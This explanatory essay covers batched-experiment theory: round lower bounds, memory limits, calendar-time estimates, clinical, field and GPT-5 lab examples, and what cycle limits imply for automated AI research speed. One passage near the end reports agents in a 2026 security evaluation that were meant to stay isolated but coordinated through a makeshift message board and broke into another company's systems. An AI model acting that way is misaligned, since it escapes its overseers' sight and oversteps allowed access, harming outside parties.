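K/W is an unreliable minimum for real problems. With a million arms and 1,000 bits of memory, K/W is 1,000, but the full lower bound multiplies K by about 0.0018 and proves only that the learner needs at least two rounds. In this case, the bound also applies only if there are more than 10²³ trials, even if its unspecified constants are as small as 1. The mechanism is still convincing, and the algorithm's schedule shows how quickly rounds can add up when memory is short.

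For a research organization, memory means the information that influences the plan for the next round. A company that screens a million compounds and stores 30 bits about each has about four megabytes of data, which is more than enough to avoid the problem. But if its planners see only a one-page summary, they have about 24,000 bits, and K/W is about 40. Organizations could end up in that position if they don't record failed experiments, if staff leave without passing on what they know, or if nobody consults the records. Since storage is cheap, these are mostly management problems, and an organization can fix them without running extra rounds.

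In August 2026 Lyu and Huang extended the analysis to continuous ranges under the Lipschitz condition. With d settings, near-optimal regret requires at least on the order of log log T rounds, and (M − 1)W also has to be at least of order

T^(d/(d+2))

up to logarithmic factors. This is roughly the number of cells in a grid fine enough for near-optimal regret, so it takes the place of K. For two settings and a million trials it is 1,000, and a learner with 100 bits needs about 11 rounds, ignoring constants. With eight settings it is about 63,000, and the same learner needs more than 600.

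Missing this target adds little regret, however, because regret grows only as a small power of the shortfall, with an exponent of 1/10 for two settings and 1/88 for eight. With 100 bits and five rounds, the formula gives about 10% more regret than the best rate for two settings and about 6% more for eight, again ignoring constants and logarithms. So a learner needs the 600 rounds only to reach the best possible rate.

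### Matching problems to numbers of rounds

The table gives orders of magnitude, omitting constants and, in several rows, logarithmic factors. The regret rows give the number of rounds, which is one more than the number of cycles.

| Type of problem | Number of rounds | Trials per round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of arms, worst-case regret | log log T | Any sizes that add up to T |
| Linear, Lipschitz, kernel or smooth contextual bandit, worst-case regret | log log T | Any sizes that add up to T |
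| Ordered search among N candidates | log N / log(c + 1) | c |
| Chain of D stages with b outcomes each | D / log_b(1 + (b − 1)w) | w |
| Reinforcement learning over H steps, low regret | Between H/log_A(T) and H, plus log log T | Any sizes that add up to T episodes |
| Reinforcement learning over H steps, good final policy | Between H/log_d(NH) and H; dH with one deterministic policy per round | N episodes, polynomial in the size of the problem |
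| Convex optimization with creases, d settings, error ε | 1/ε², up to about √d | Polynomial in d |
| Submodular maximization over n items | Between log n / log log n and log n | Polynomial in n |
| Causal discovery with n variables | Any number r up to about log n | Total interventions up to r × n^(1/r) times the minimum |
| K arms with W bits of memory, worst-case regret | At least K/W | Any sizes that add up to T |
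| Lipschitz bandit with d settings and W bits of memory, worst-case regret | The larger of log log T and T^(d/(d+2))/W | Any sizes that add up to T |

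## Converting rounds into calendar time

Converting a number of rounds into weeks or years requires knowing how long a cycle takes and how many trials can run at once. A first estimate takes five steps.

1. Find M, the number of rounds that information requires, from the goal and the type of problem.
2. Divide the total number of trials, T, by the capacity, B, and round up. This is the number of rounds that capacity requires.
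3. Take the larger of the two numbers.
4. Subtract one if the goal is low regret, since nobody uses the results of the last round.
5. Multiply by the length of a cycle, which is the preparation time plus the running time plus the analysis time.

Suppose a laboratory has a million trials to run and room for 1,000 at once. It needs 1,000 rounds to run them all. With unlimited room, it would need only about four rounds to stay within a factor of 2 of the sequential worst-case rate, so limited capacity increases the number of rounds by a factor of about 250.

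### Which limit applies

When capacity is the limit, step 5 overstates the time, because the laboratory doesn't have to stop and replan after every 1,000 trials. It can plan a large round and feed it through the equipment in *loads* of up to B trials. The four-round plan for a million trials ends its rounds after 1,580, 63,100, 398,000 and 1,000,000 trials, so the rounds take 2, 62, 335 and 602 loads. Only three pauses for analysis are necessary. A better formula is

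time to the final choice = C × (preparation + analysis) + L × running time

where C is the number of cycles and L is the number of loads before the last round. The last round uses the chosen arm, often outside the laboratory, so its 602 loads don't delay the choice.

Suppose that each load runs for one day and that preparation and analysis together take 14 days per cycle. The four-round plan then gives these times:

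| Capacity (B) | Loads before the final choice | Days to the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 399 | 441 |
| 10,000 | 42 | 84 |
| 100,000 | 6 | 48 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 45 |

The first tenfold increase in capacity cuts the time by four fifths, but the last saves only three days. The larger of the formula's two terms shows which limit applies. At a capacity of 1,000, running takes 399 days and everything else takes 42, so buying more equipment would help most. At 100,000, halving the time spent on preparation and analysis would save 21 days, far more than adding equipment would.

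If the two requirements are close, the larger one underestimates the number of loads. With a capacity of 250,000, both are four, but the rounds are uneven and take 1, 1, 2 and 3 loads, or seven in all. The total never exceeds T/B, rounded up, by more than M − 1.

A small laboratory also loses less by working in parallel. If its capacity is at most √T, it can review the results after every load, and the first load adds at most about √T to its regret, even if one arm is far better. Its worst-case regret therefore has the same order as under fully sequential experimentation, without specially chosen round sizes.

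In best-arm identification, the total number of trials isn't fixed in advance, and extra rounds can reduce it. The layered problem with about a million arms needed 1.1 trillion trials in one round but 42 million in ten. The table converts those totals into loads for three capacities, with the same simplifications as before.

| Planned rounds | Loads at B = 1 million | Loads at B = 20 million | Loads at B = 2 billion |
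|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,099,512 | 54,976 | 550 |
| 2 | 2,148 | 108 | 2 |
| 5 | 85 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 10 |

If analysis is quick, the fastest of these plans has ten rounds at the smallest capacity, five at the middle one and two at the largest. A laboratory with little equipment should therefore review its results more often than one with a lot.

### Waiting six months for each outcome

Perchet and colleagues use the example of a clinical study that checked for sexually transmitted infections after six months. The study would take 1.5 years with their round sizes and up to 28 years, or 56 rounds, with UCB2.

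The calculation counts one six-month wait per round, including the last, so 56 rounds take 28 years and three rounds take 1.5 years. But the last wait comes after the final choice of treatment. Before that choice, a three-round plan has two waits, totaling one year, and a 56-round plan has 55, totaling 27.5 years.

Neither figure includes time for enrolling patients or analysing data. If these steps add three months per cycle, the three-round plan reaches its final choice after 1.5 years and UCB2 after about 41 years. Perchet and colleagues also note that cancer trials often measure survival after one or three years. If the trial measures three-year survival, the waits alone take six years in the three-round plan and 165 years with UCB2.

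### Starting the next round early

So far the clinic has stopped enrolling while it waits for results. It could instead keep enrolling, which saves time but means treating some patients without knowing the latest outcomes.

Take the clinic with 1,000 patients, cure rates of 60% and 50%, and a first round of 200. Suppose it enrols two patients a day and each outcome takes 180 days to observe. If it pauses enrolment after the first round, it needs 100 days to enrol that round, 180 days to wait for the last outcome and 400 days to enrol everyone else, 680 days in total. If it keeps enrolling, it finishes in 500 days, but it treats another 360 patients during the wait, half of them with the worse treatment. This saves 180 days but raises regret by about 15 lost cures, from 16 to about 31.

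The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Suppose a learner alternates between two arms until a test favors one of them, then uses that arm for good. If each result arrives d trials late, the learner makes the same decision from the same results, but d trials later. Half of those extra trials go to the worse arm, so

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + dΔ/2

where Δ is the gap. This additive form is standard for delayed results when rewards are stable. In the clinic, d is 360 and Δ is 0.1, so the bound allows 18 extra lost cures. The actual increase is smaller because fewer patients remain to suffer if the clinic's final choice is wrong.

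The delay d is measured in trials, so it grows with the speed of enrolment. If a programme enrols a million patients at a steady rate over 18 months and outcomes take six months, d is about 333,000. With a gap of 0.5, the extra term is about 83,000 units of reward. Steady enrolment has the same weakness as rounds of equal size. The remedy is to enrol slowly at first and faster as results come in.

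Overlap also can't shorten the time between starting a trial and making the first decision that uses its result. If outcomes take six months, 18 months allow at most three successive decisions that each depend on trials ordered by the previous decision.

Another way to save time is to measure an outcome that appears sooner. The lecture slides *Adaptive field experiments* recommend such *surrogate outcomes* for studies in which the real outcome takes months. If a one-month measurement can replace the six-month one, the two waits in the clinical example take two months in total instead of a year. But the surrogate may rank the treatments differently from the real outcome, and adding more patients would not correct that error.

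### Simulations of few rounds against many

Perchet and colleagues also compared their five-round designs with UCB2 in simulations with four kinds of noise, repeating each simulation 100 times. With normally distributed results and between 10,000 and 40,000 trials, their minimax round sizes had lower regret than UCB2, which used roughly 50 rounds. If each outcome takes six months to observe, five rounds require 4 waits between rounds, or 2 years, while 50 rounds require 49 waits, or about 24.5 years.

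UCB2 did better in most of the other comparisons. The main exception was noise with occasional extreme values, for which UCB2 was not designed. The batched policies performed well there because averages over a large round are less sensitive to such values. The simulations don't measure how much the fifth round contributed, since every batched plan had five rounds. They show that about 45 additional updates can add very little, at least with an algorithm that doesn't make the best use of them.

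Gao and colleagues did vary the number of rounds. In their three-arm simulations with 50,000 trials, four rounds were enough to come close to UCB1, a standard algorithm that updates after every trial. This agrees with the rate formula, which gives 2.2 times the sequential rate for three rounds and 1.4 times for four. The fourth round is therefore worth running if a cycle takes a week, but may not be if it takes three years.

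### Field experiments in waves

Economists who test policies often care more about which policy to adopt afterwards than about the people in the experiment. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice*, designed a method for choosing that policy. *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification* (2021) points out that this is the same problem as best-arm identification, so every wave of the experiment, including the last, counts as a cycle.

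After each wave, the method calculates the probability p that each treatment is the best one and assigns people in the next wave in proportion to p(1 − p). If three treatments have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, their shares are about 46%, 35% and 20%. The leading treatment never gets more than half the wave, which leaves enough people to test the others. A rule designed to benefit the participants, such as Thompson sampling, would give the leading treatment 70%.

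Kasy and Sautmann used the method to choose among six ways of recruiting farmers to a telephone advice service in India. The six combined two call times with three options for a text message beforehand. According to AEA RCT Registry records, 2,234 farmers were assigned to a morning call with a message 24 hours ahead, and only 366 to an evening call with no message.

In simulations calibrated to real data, the method led to better policy choices than both ordinary bandit algorithms and designs that ignored interim results. The slides conclude that a small number of waves "already helps a lot", but less so when the sample is much too small for the effects in question. The experiment in India shows that the method is practical, but a single run can't show what one more wave would have added. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the published theory is wrong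 about how fast the expected loss from a wrong policy choice shrinks.

Glance, a company that shows news and videos on phone lock screens, has much less time to learn. Its staff produce about 200 items an hour, and around 70% of them are out of date within 48 hours. If each round takes an hour, one of these items can go through at most 48 rounds before it expires, and most of its audience is gone long before then.

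In *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) adapted Gao and colleagues' elimination policy to this problem. They tested a version with one exploration stage, which used about 20% of its impressions for new items and updated its estimates every hour. In a 14-day experiment, this policy chose items for 514,111 users, while the company's neural network chose items for a control group. The policy increased viewing time per user per day by 4.32% and click-throughs by 7.48%.

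The neural network predicted each user's interest from past behavior and the content of the item, but when other users ignored an item, it didn't directly correct its prediction for that item. The gain is therefore mostly evidence for using early results at all. The two systems also differed in that only the network personalized its choices.

For the value of further rounds, Jia and colleagues offer theory and simulations on the company's data. They assume that the items' average rewards are spread over a continuous range, with no large empty stretches and no extreme clusters. With k new items, n impressions per hour and c cycles per item, the average loss per impression is then of order

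(k/n)^(c/(c+2))

up to logarithmic factors, as long as k is large enough to make c cycles useful. For 150 items and 32,000 impressions, this is about 0.17 with one cycle, 0.07 with two and 0.04 with three. A second cycle therefore divides the loss by about 2.4 and a third by about 1.7. In the simulations, policies with three or four stages clearly outperformed those with one or two when users were scarce relative to items. When there are only a few items, one stage usually identifies the best and a second has nothing to do.

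### A closed-loop laboratory

In 2025 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. GPT-5 designed mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. Robots tested the mixtures and returned the results, and GPT-5 planned the next round. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report six rounds in six months:

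| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What changed besides the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | (starting point) |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Little |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | New ingredients |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis software, a paper on the best earlier recipe, better DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A new way of selecting designs |

Each plate normally held four copies of every mixture. The rows add up to 28,008 mixtures, but Smith and colleagues report 29,527 for the same 480 plates. Their paper and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also give larger totals of about 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates. These differences don't affect the number of rounds.

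The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best earlier one. The lowest cost fell in every round, but much of the improvement came in round 4, when the tools, the literature and the materials all changed at once. Round 5 gives the clearest evidence for the value of one more cycle, because the team used much the same approach as in round 4, and costs fell while protein yields rose. But this is a single comparison, and round 5 also tested about a third more mixtures. There was also no control laboratory that tested 28,000 mixtures without feedback.

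OpenAI says that GPT-5 set the new record in three rounds over two months once it had the tools and the paper. Those rounds also drew on results from the three earlier rounds, so an estimate for a similar project starting from scratch should count all six.

A reaction usually incubates for 20 hours, while each of the last three rounds took about 20 days. One incubation is therefore about 4% of a cycle, so faster reactions would hardly have shortened the project. The rest of the time must have gone to preparation, analysis and running plates one after another. People reformulated stock solutions during the first round, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and prepared new DNA and cell extract after the third round.

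The project also didn't have a fixed list of arms, because GPT-5 proposed more than 20 additional ingredients, several of which ended up in the best recipes. A single huge first round could not have included options that the team added only after reading GPT-5's analysis of earlier rounds.

Letting a model choose the trials can also add a cycle at the end. In the last round, mixtures containing spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, versus 0.131 for the rest. But GPT-5 decided which mixtures got spermidine, so those mixtures may have been better in other ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes statistical corrections for adaptive experiments, but they require known assignment probabilities, which a language model's choices don't provide. Smith and colleagues call GPT-5's explanations plausible but say they need further experiments.

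### Common errors

Dividing trials into equal rounds can make an experiment extremely slow. A million trials need 1,000 equal rounds to achieve near-optimal worst-case regret. If each outcome takes six months to observe, those rounds require 999 waits, or about 500 years. The uneven four-round plan has three waits and takes 1.5 years.

Planners also tend to overestimate effect sizes. An effect half as large as expected takes about four times as many trials to detect. If capacity is the limit, the experiment takes about four times as long. If waiting for results is the limit, the learner can put the extra trials into one larger round, so the mistake may add only one cycle. An experiment with a single planned analysis and no budget for another round can't correct the mistake this way.

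During a long experiment, outside conditions can change the outcome by more than the treatment does. In the Glance study, average daily viewing time in the control group fell from 176 seconds in May to 137 in July, probably because a severe wave of Covid-19 had kept people at home in May. In the group with the new policy, it fell from 176 to 143 seconds. A before-and-after comparison of that group would have suggested that the policy reduced viewing by 19%, when it actually increased it.

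Testing every surviving arm equally often in each round protects against changes that affect all arms alike, because each arm's average then covers the same periods. Methods that change each arm's share of trials from round to round lose this protection if the analyst simply pools the results. An arm that got most of its trials in a good month will look better than it is.

Finally, it is easy to count the final deployment as a cycle by mistake. A three-round plan with a regret goal has only two waits, so counting three overstates the time to a decision by half. With 56 rounds the error is under 2%, so it matters most for the short plans that the theory supports. When the goal is to name the best arm, the last wait does count, and leaving it out makes the estimate one cycle too short.

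## What the bounds imply for the speed of automated AI research

AI companies are trying to automate their own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could do the work of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands such a company employs now. Better AI systems would then do faster research, which would produce still better systems. An "intelligence explosion" is this loop running fast enough to compress years of progress into months or less.

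The theorems on rounds suggest that research may have a minimum duration, however many automated researchers take part. They can run many more experiments in parallel, but a learner still needs some minimum number of cycles, and each cycle takes time.

There is no known published derivation of this limit from the bandit theorems. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, makes the closest argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), but he doesn't use bandit theory. The estimate below is therefore a new and untested application of the theorems, with illustrative numbers.

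### Stages, cycles and the length of a cycle

The simplest version multiplies three quantities:

duration = dependent stages × cycles per stage × length of a cycle

A stage is dependent if its experiments can't start until the previous stage has finished. Finding a better training recipe, training a model with it, and using that model to find the next recipe are three dependent stages. Only the longest chain of dependent stages counts toward the total, because other work can go on alongside it.

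A project with ten dependent stages, three cycles per stage and two weeks per cycle would take 60 weeks. Three cycles keep a learner with a million trials within a factor of 2 of the sequential worst-case rate. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

| Stages | Cycles per stage | Length of a cycle | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 weeks | 60 weeks |
| 10 | 1 | 2 weeks | 20 weeks |
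| 10 | 5 | 2 weeks | 100 weeks |
| 2 | 3 | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 50 | 3 | 2 weeks | 300 weeks |
| 10 | 3 | 5 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 10 | 3 | 3 months | 7.5 years |

The bandit theorems determine only the number of cycles per stage, which varies little. For the worst-case goal, it is two cycles for a thousand trials per stage and five for 10²⁴. When only the final choice matters, as is usual in computer experiments, one large enough round is enough. For a fixed list of options, the theorems therefore give a minimum of one cycle per stage, or 20 weeks here. Whether more cycles are needed depends on how many trials the laboratory can run.

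The theorems don't give the number of stages, which depends on the research. Extra agents can merge some stages into one round by running every possible follow-up experiment in advance. But if every experiment has ten possible outcomes, 1,200 agents running one experiment each can cover only four stages in a round, and 20 million can cover only eight.

Cycle length varies most. In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of AI agents try to improve the training of a small language model, and each experiment is a five-minute run on one chip. Training a leading model, by contrast, can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Three months is long enough for about 26,000 five-minute runs, one after another.

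The speed of progress depends on how much each stage improves the technology as well as how long the stage takes. If better researchers find improvements twice as large at each stage, progress is twice as fast even though no cycle is shorter. A minimum duration for ten stages therefore limits the speed of progress only if the improvement per stage is also limited.

### Steps that have to wait

Trammell imagines a team trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. With an accurate simulator they could test many changes in parallel, but somebody would have to build it first.

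Standard growth models leave this out. They include diminishing returns, so doubling the number of researchers may not double the pace of progress. But they assume that every further doubling raises the pace by the same proportion, so enough researchers could achieve any rate of progress at any time.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research doesn't work like this. One is the *serial depth* of experiments. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but can't shorten each run indefinitely. A company also couldn't avoid the wait by trying every possible model. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) versions, far too many to store, let alone test.

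Computer scientists have a formal theory of such waiting. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem "inherently serial" if no circuit can solve it with both a manageable number of components (growing at most as a power of the input size) and very few layers (growing at most as a power of the logarithm of the input size). They rely on the widely held but unproven belief that some problems ordinary computers solve efficiently are inherently serial.

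One example is a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight simple rules determine each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. No known general method can find a cell's state after a million updates without working through the updates in order. A larger computer can update all the cells at once, but it still has to finish each update before starting the next.

Liu and colleagues extend the idea to reasoning and reinforcement learning. They cite experiments on mathematics problems in which, for the same total amount of generated text, one long chain of reasoning did better than a majority vote among many short ones. In a simulated walking task, doubling the number of layers in a neural network produced better results than making each layer 16 times as wide.

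This kind of seriality occurs within an experiment, so it affects the length of a cycle. In the bandit model, all trials in a round finish together after one unit of time, whatever computation they involve. Even a single round could therefore take a long time in practice. Liu and colleagues also name two limits on their argument. A problem may be serial in the worst case but not in most of the instances people care about, and an approximate parallel answer may be good enough. AI research often needs only an approximate answer, such as which of two training recipes is better.

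### When training runs set the pace

Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important time-consuming process in AI research, but they say there is no direct evidence on how much such processes would slow an intelligence explosion. Their calculation of the speed-up omits these processes, so we can add a minimum waiting time and see how the result changes.

One projection assumes full automation and starts with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, a figure inferred from estimates based on past progress. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

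The third doubling in this sequence takes 2.6 months, less than a three-month training run, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Suppose instead that each doubling needs at least one experiment or training run that nobody can shorten, so that no doubling can take less than some fixed time. The first nine doublings then go as follows.

| Minimum time per doubling | Time for nine doublings | Highest possible speed, relative to the start |
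|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | No limit |
| 2 weeks | 17 months | 10 times |
| 6 weeks | 19.5 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 months | 29 months | 1.5 times |

One stage of the illustrative project takes six weeks, or three two-week cycles. A two-week minimum makes no difference over these nine doublings. A three-month minimum adds only a year to the total but almost eliminates the acceleration. So whether the limit matters depends on whether progress needs full training runs or can continue with shorter experiments.

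The calculation also assumes one doubling per wait. If one three-month run could combine improvements worth two doublings, the highest speed would be 3 times the initial speed instead of 1.5 times.

Chan and colleagues mention two ways to avoid long runs, though they say it is unclear how far either can go. Developers can improve the same model repeatedly after its main training, or they can train more efficiently, so that a new system reaches a given level of ability with less computation. If training efficiency doubles, a company can repeat a three-month run in about six weeks on the same chips, but it saves no time if it uses the gain to train a more capable model for another three months.

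### Coordinating a million researchers

Trammell's other reason is that researchers have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they can make plans that don't duplicate one another, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. The bandit model leaves out the need to coordinate, because one learner plans every trial and reads every result.

He calls the tools for dividing and recombining research "parallelization technology". An example is Anthropic's development of agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project. In his model, effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. That leads to three cases after full automation:

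1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the number of effective researchers grows, the standard models' conclusions hold.
2. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

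Trammell doesn't put numbers on these cases, but Chan and colleagues' formula can give a rough idea. In it, software quality A grows at a rate proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ = 1.40 measures the returns to more research labor and β = 1.01 measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. This assumes the useful workforce grows in proportion to A. If it grows only in proportion to A^z, the exponent becomes zλ − β.

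| Growth in useful researchers when software quality doubles | Exponent z | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 76% | 17 months |
| 87% | 0.9 | 84% | 26 months |
| 74% | 0.8 | 93% | 55 months |
| 65% | 0.72 | 100% | Never |

The first row corresponds to Trammell's first case, the next two to his second, and the last to his third. This toy version assumes that coordination is the limit from the start. A fairly small change in z moves the result from a year and a half to never. Data on past progress can't settle the value of z because, as Trammell suggests, a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit.

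He expects automated researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with identical knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment records. That could allow a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together, though there would still be a limit. Copies of one model also tend to have the same biases, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

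Poor coordination increases the number of cycles in the stage-cycle-length estimate, because agents repeat one another's experiments or plan without knowing the latest results. The minimum number of cycles stays small, but a real organization may need far more.

### Replacing or shortening experiments

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, has a page titled *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* It accepts that a very fast thinker must sometimes wait for results. Its analogy is a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, an hour of which is spent choosing groceries.

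The same arithmetic applies to a research cycle. Suppose a two-week cycle consists of 12 days of planning and analysis and two days of experiments. If AI systems plan and analyze a thousand times as fast, the 60-week project takes about 60 days. If experiments instead take 12 of the 14 days, the project still takes about 51 weeks.

However, the supplement also gives several ways intelligence can reduce the need for experiments or the time they take. These ways affect different parts of the estimate.

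**Thinking instead of testing** can remove a cycle or even a whole stage. The supplement's example is general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 and astronomers first tested on new data during the solar eclipse of May 1919. The theory already explained a known irregularity in Mercury's orbit, so a careful physicist could have been confident in it without waiting for the eclipse. This is consistent with the bandit bounds, because prior knowledge reduces the number of rounds, as it did for the clinic that knew roughly how large the gap was.

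How much this saves depends on how well the researcher can predict results. Each guess needs about a 99% chance of being right for a plan covering all ten stages to have a 90% chance of being right throughout. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed, so some saving is realistic. But Einstein is a selected example, and the comparison leaves out the many elegant theories that later tests refuted.

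**Faster tests** shorten the cycle. A laboratory can use small models in place of large ones, or run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel and combine the results. But if a training method works on small models and fails on large ones, every small test will be wrong in the same way. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on how well small tests predict large-scale results. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but other improvements may show up only at large scale.

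**Better equipment** also shortens the cycle, but building it may add a stage. The supplement cites the Human Genome Project, which mapped most of the genome in its last two years, after researchers found and removed a bottleneck by improving their methods. The earlier stages still took so long that the project finished only two years ahead of its 15-year plan, or in 13% less time than planned.

**Combining tests** means answering several questions with one complicated experiment. This saves cycles if the laboratory would otherwise take the questions one at a time. If the second question depends on the answer to the first, the combined experiment must include a test for each possible answer.

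**Designs that work either way** can remove a stage. The supplement suggests taking the ten best guesses and building a device that works whichever is true, and notes that the first GPS satellites carried two clock programs, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. Covering two possibilities was easy, but three separate questions with ten plausible answers each would give 1,000 combinations, and a design that works for all of them may not exist.

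Of the replies, using faster tests probably affects the estimate most, because cycle length has the widest range. Prediction matters most for projects with many stages. None of the replies depends much on reducing the three cycles within a stage, which can save at most two thirds of the stage's time unless the stage is eliminated.

### Feedback loops and computing power

Experiments in AI also need computing power, which automated researchers can't multiply as quickly as they can multiply themselves. Tom Davidson discusses this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. Economists often describe production with a formula in which a parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace another. If labor and computing power start out equally important and ρ is negative, unlimited research labor with fixed computing power can speed up progress by at most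 a factor of

2^(−1/ρ)

An estimate from American manufacturing, ρ = −0.4, gives a limit of about six times the present speed. If ρ is −0.2, the limit is 32 times, and if ρ is 0, there is no limit. Economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies limits between about 2 and 100 times the present speed.

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same computers, and more capable researchers can choose better experiments or stop bad ones early. Adding workers to a factory brings no comparable gain. He also points out that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the world can run fewer experiments near the largest scale than it could ten years ago. Algorithms have kept improving anyway.

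He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute by a factor of at least 100,000 in under a year, though he calls the numbers very tentative. His argument is more about computing capacity than waiting time. A company with unlimited chips would have no compute limit in his formula, but it would still have to wait for each run to finish. His points about smaller experiments and early stopping do bear on duration, since both shorten cycles.

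Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, concludes that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress. Davidson says it assumed ρ = 0, which he now thinks is probably a little too high.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds other parts of the economy. Better technology in one research field helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. If these feedback loops together are stronger than diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a "singularity", where the model's output becomes infinite. Bottlenecks don't change the conclusion if tasks are automated fast enough.

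The bottlenecks in that result are tasks that AI systems can't yet do. Automation removes these one by one, but a fixed waiting time remains. Output can become infinite by a certain date only if its doubling time keeps shrinking toward zero, eventually to less than a second. This can't happen if research cycles have a minimum length and each can achieve only a limited improvement. A minimum length doesn't rule out the years of very fast growth that come before that date in the model, and the argument over an intelligence explosion is mainly about those years.

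### Measurements with growing numbers of agents

The largest reported number of agents working together is about 1,200, well below the millions in the forecasts. OpenAI ran them in a July 2026 security evaluation. They were supposed to work in isolation, but Chan and colleagues report that they coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into another company's systems. The figure comes from one evaluation, so we can't infer from it how many agents OpenAI uses for research.

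The figure of millions comes from a calculation by Chan and colleagues. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of text, per day, and that an AI system needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, which they treat as uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. The calculation uses all the company's capacity for running models, and the researchers' experiments would also need computing power.

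Trammell proposes an experiment to find out how well such a workforce could work in parallel. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. At some group size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Researchers could then improve the coordination tools and see how much that size changes. Because every group starts with the same problem, the comparison would separate the limits of parallel work from the tendency of problems to get harder as easy improvements run out.

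No published result seems to match this design for NanoGPT yet, although researchers already use the problem. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists a large automated search over NanoGPT training by the company Prime Intellect, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 study by METR, which evaluates AI systems, on an "expenditure horizon" for NanoGPT. Expenditure is a different variable from group size, since the same budget can pay for one agent for a month or many agents for an hour.

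*Agensh* (2026) is the closest match in design. It gives groups of 1 to 1,024 agents, all using the same model, up to six hours to reproduce existing software, such as the document converter pandoc. The version written by one agent passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. On average, each doubling added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that.

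*Agensh* also reports how long groups of different sizes took to reach the same score. Groups of 8, 32 and 128 agents first passed more than 30% of the pandoc tests at the 90-, 60- and 30-minute checkpoints, respectively. Sixteen times as many agents thus took about a third of the time, though the checkpoints are too coarse to give an exact ratio. Writing software to match a known program also requires less discovery than AI research does.

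In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested an automated machine-learning researcher developed at Meta on 30 past competitions, scoring it by its average percentile on their leaderboards. They tested two versions, with one chip per agent: a shared version, in which agents built on the best solutions any of them had found, and one in which each attempt started from scratch.

| Agents | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
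|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4, sharing results | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8, sharing results | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, starting from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Eight agents that shared results did better in 24 hours than one agent did in 72, which means that much of the single agent's waiting was avoidable. Going from four agents to eight hardly helped after the first few hours. Without sharing, eight agents finished with about the same score as one. The run without sharing resembles a single large round, except that each agent could still test and correct its own work during an attempt. The 11-point advantage of sharing at 72 hours is some of the most direct evidence that repeated cycles matter in machine-learning research, although each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

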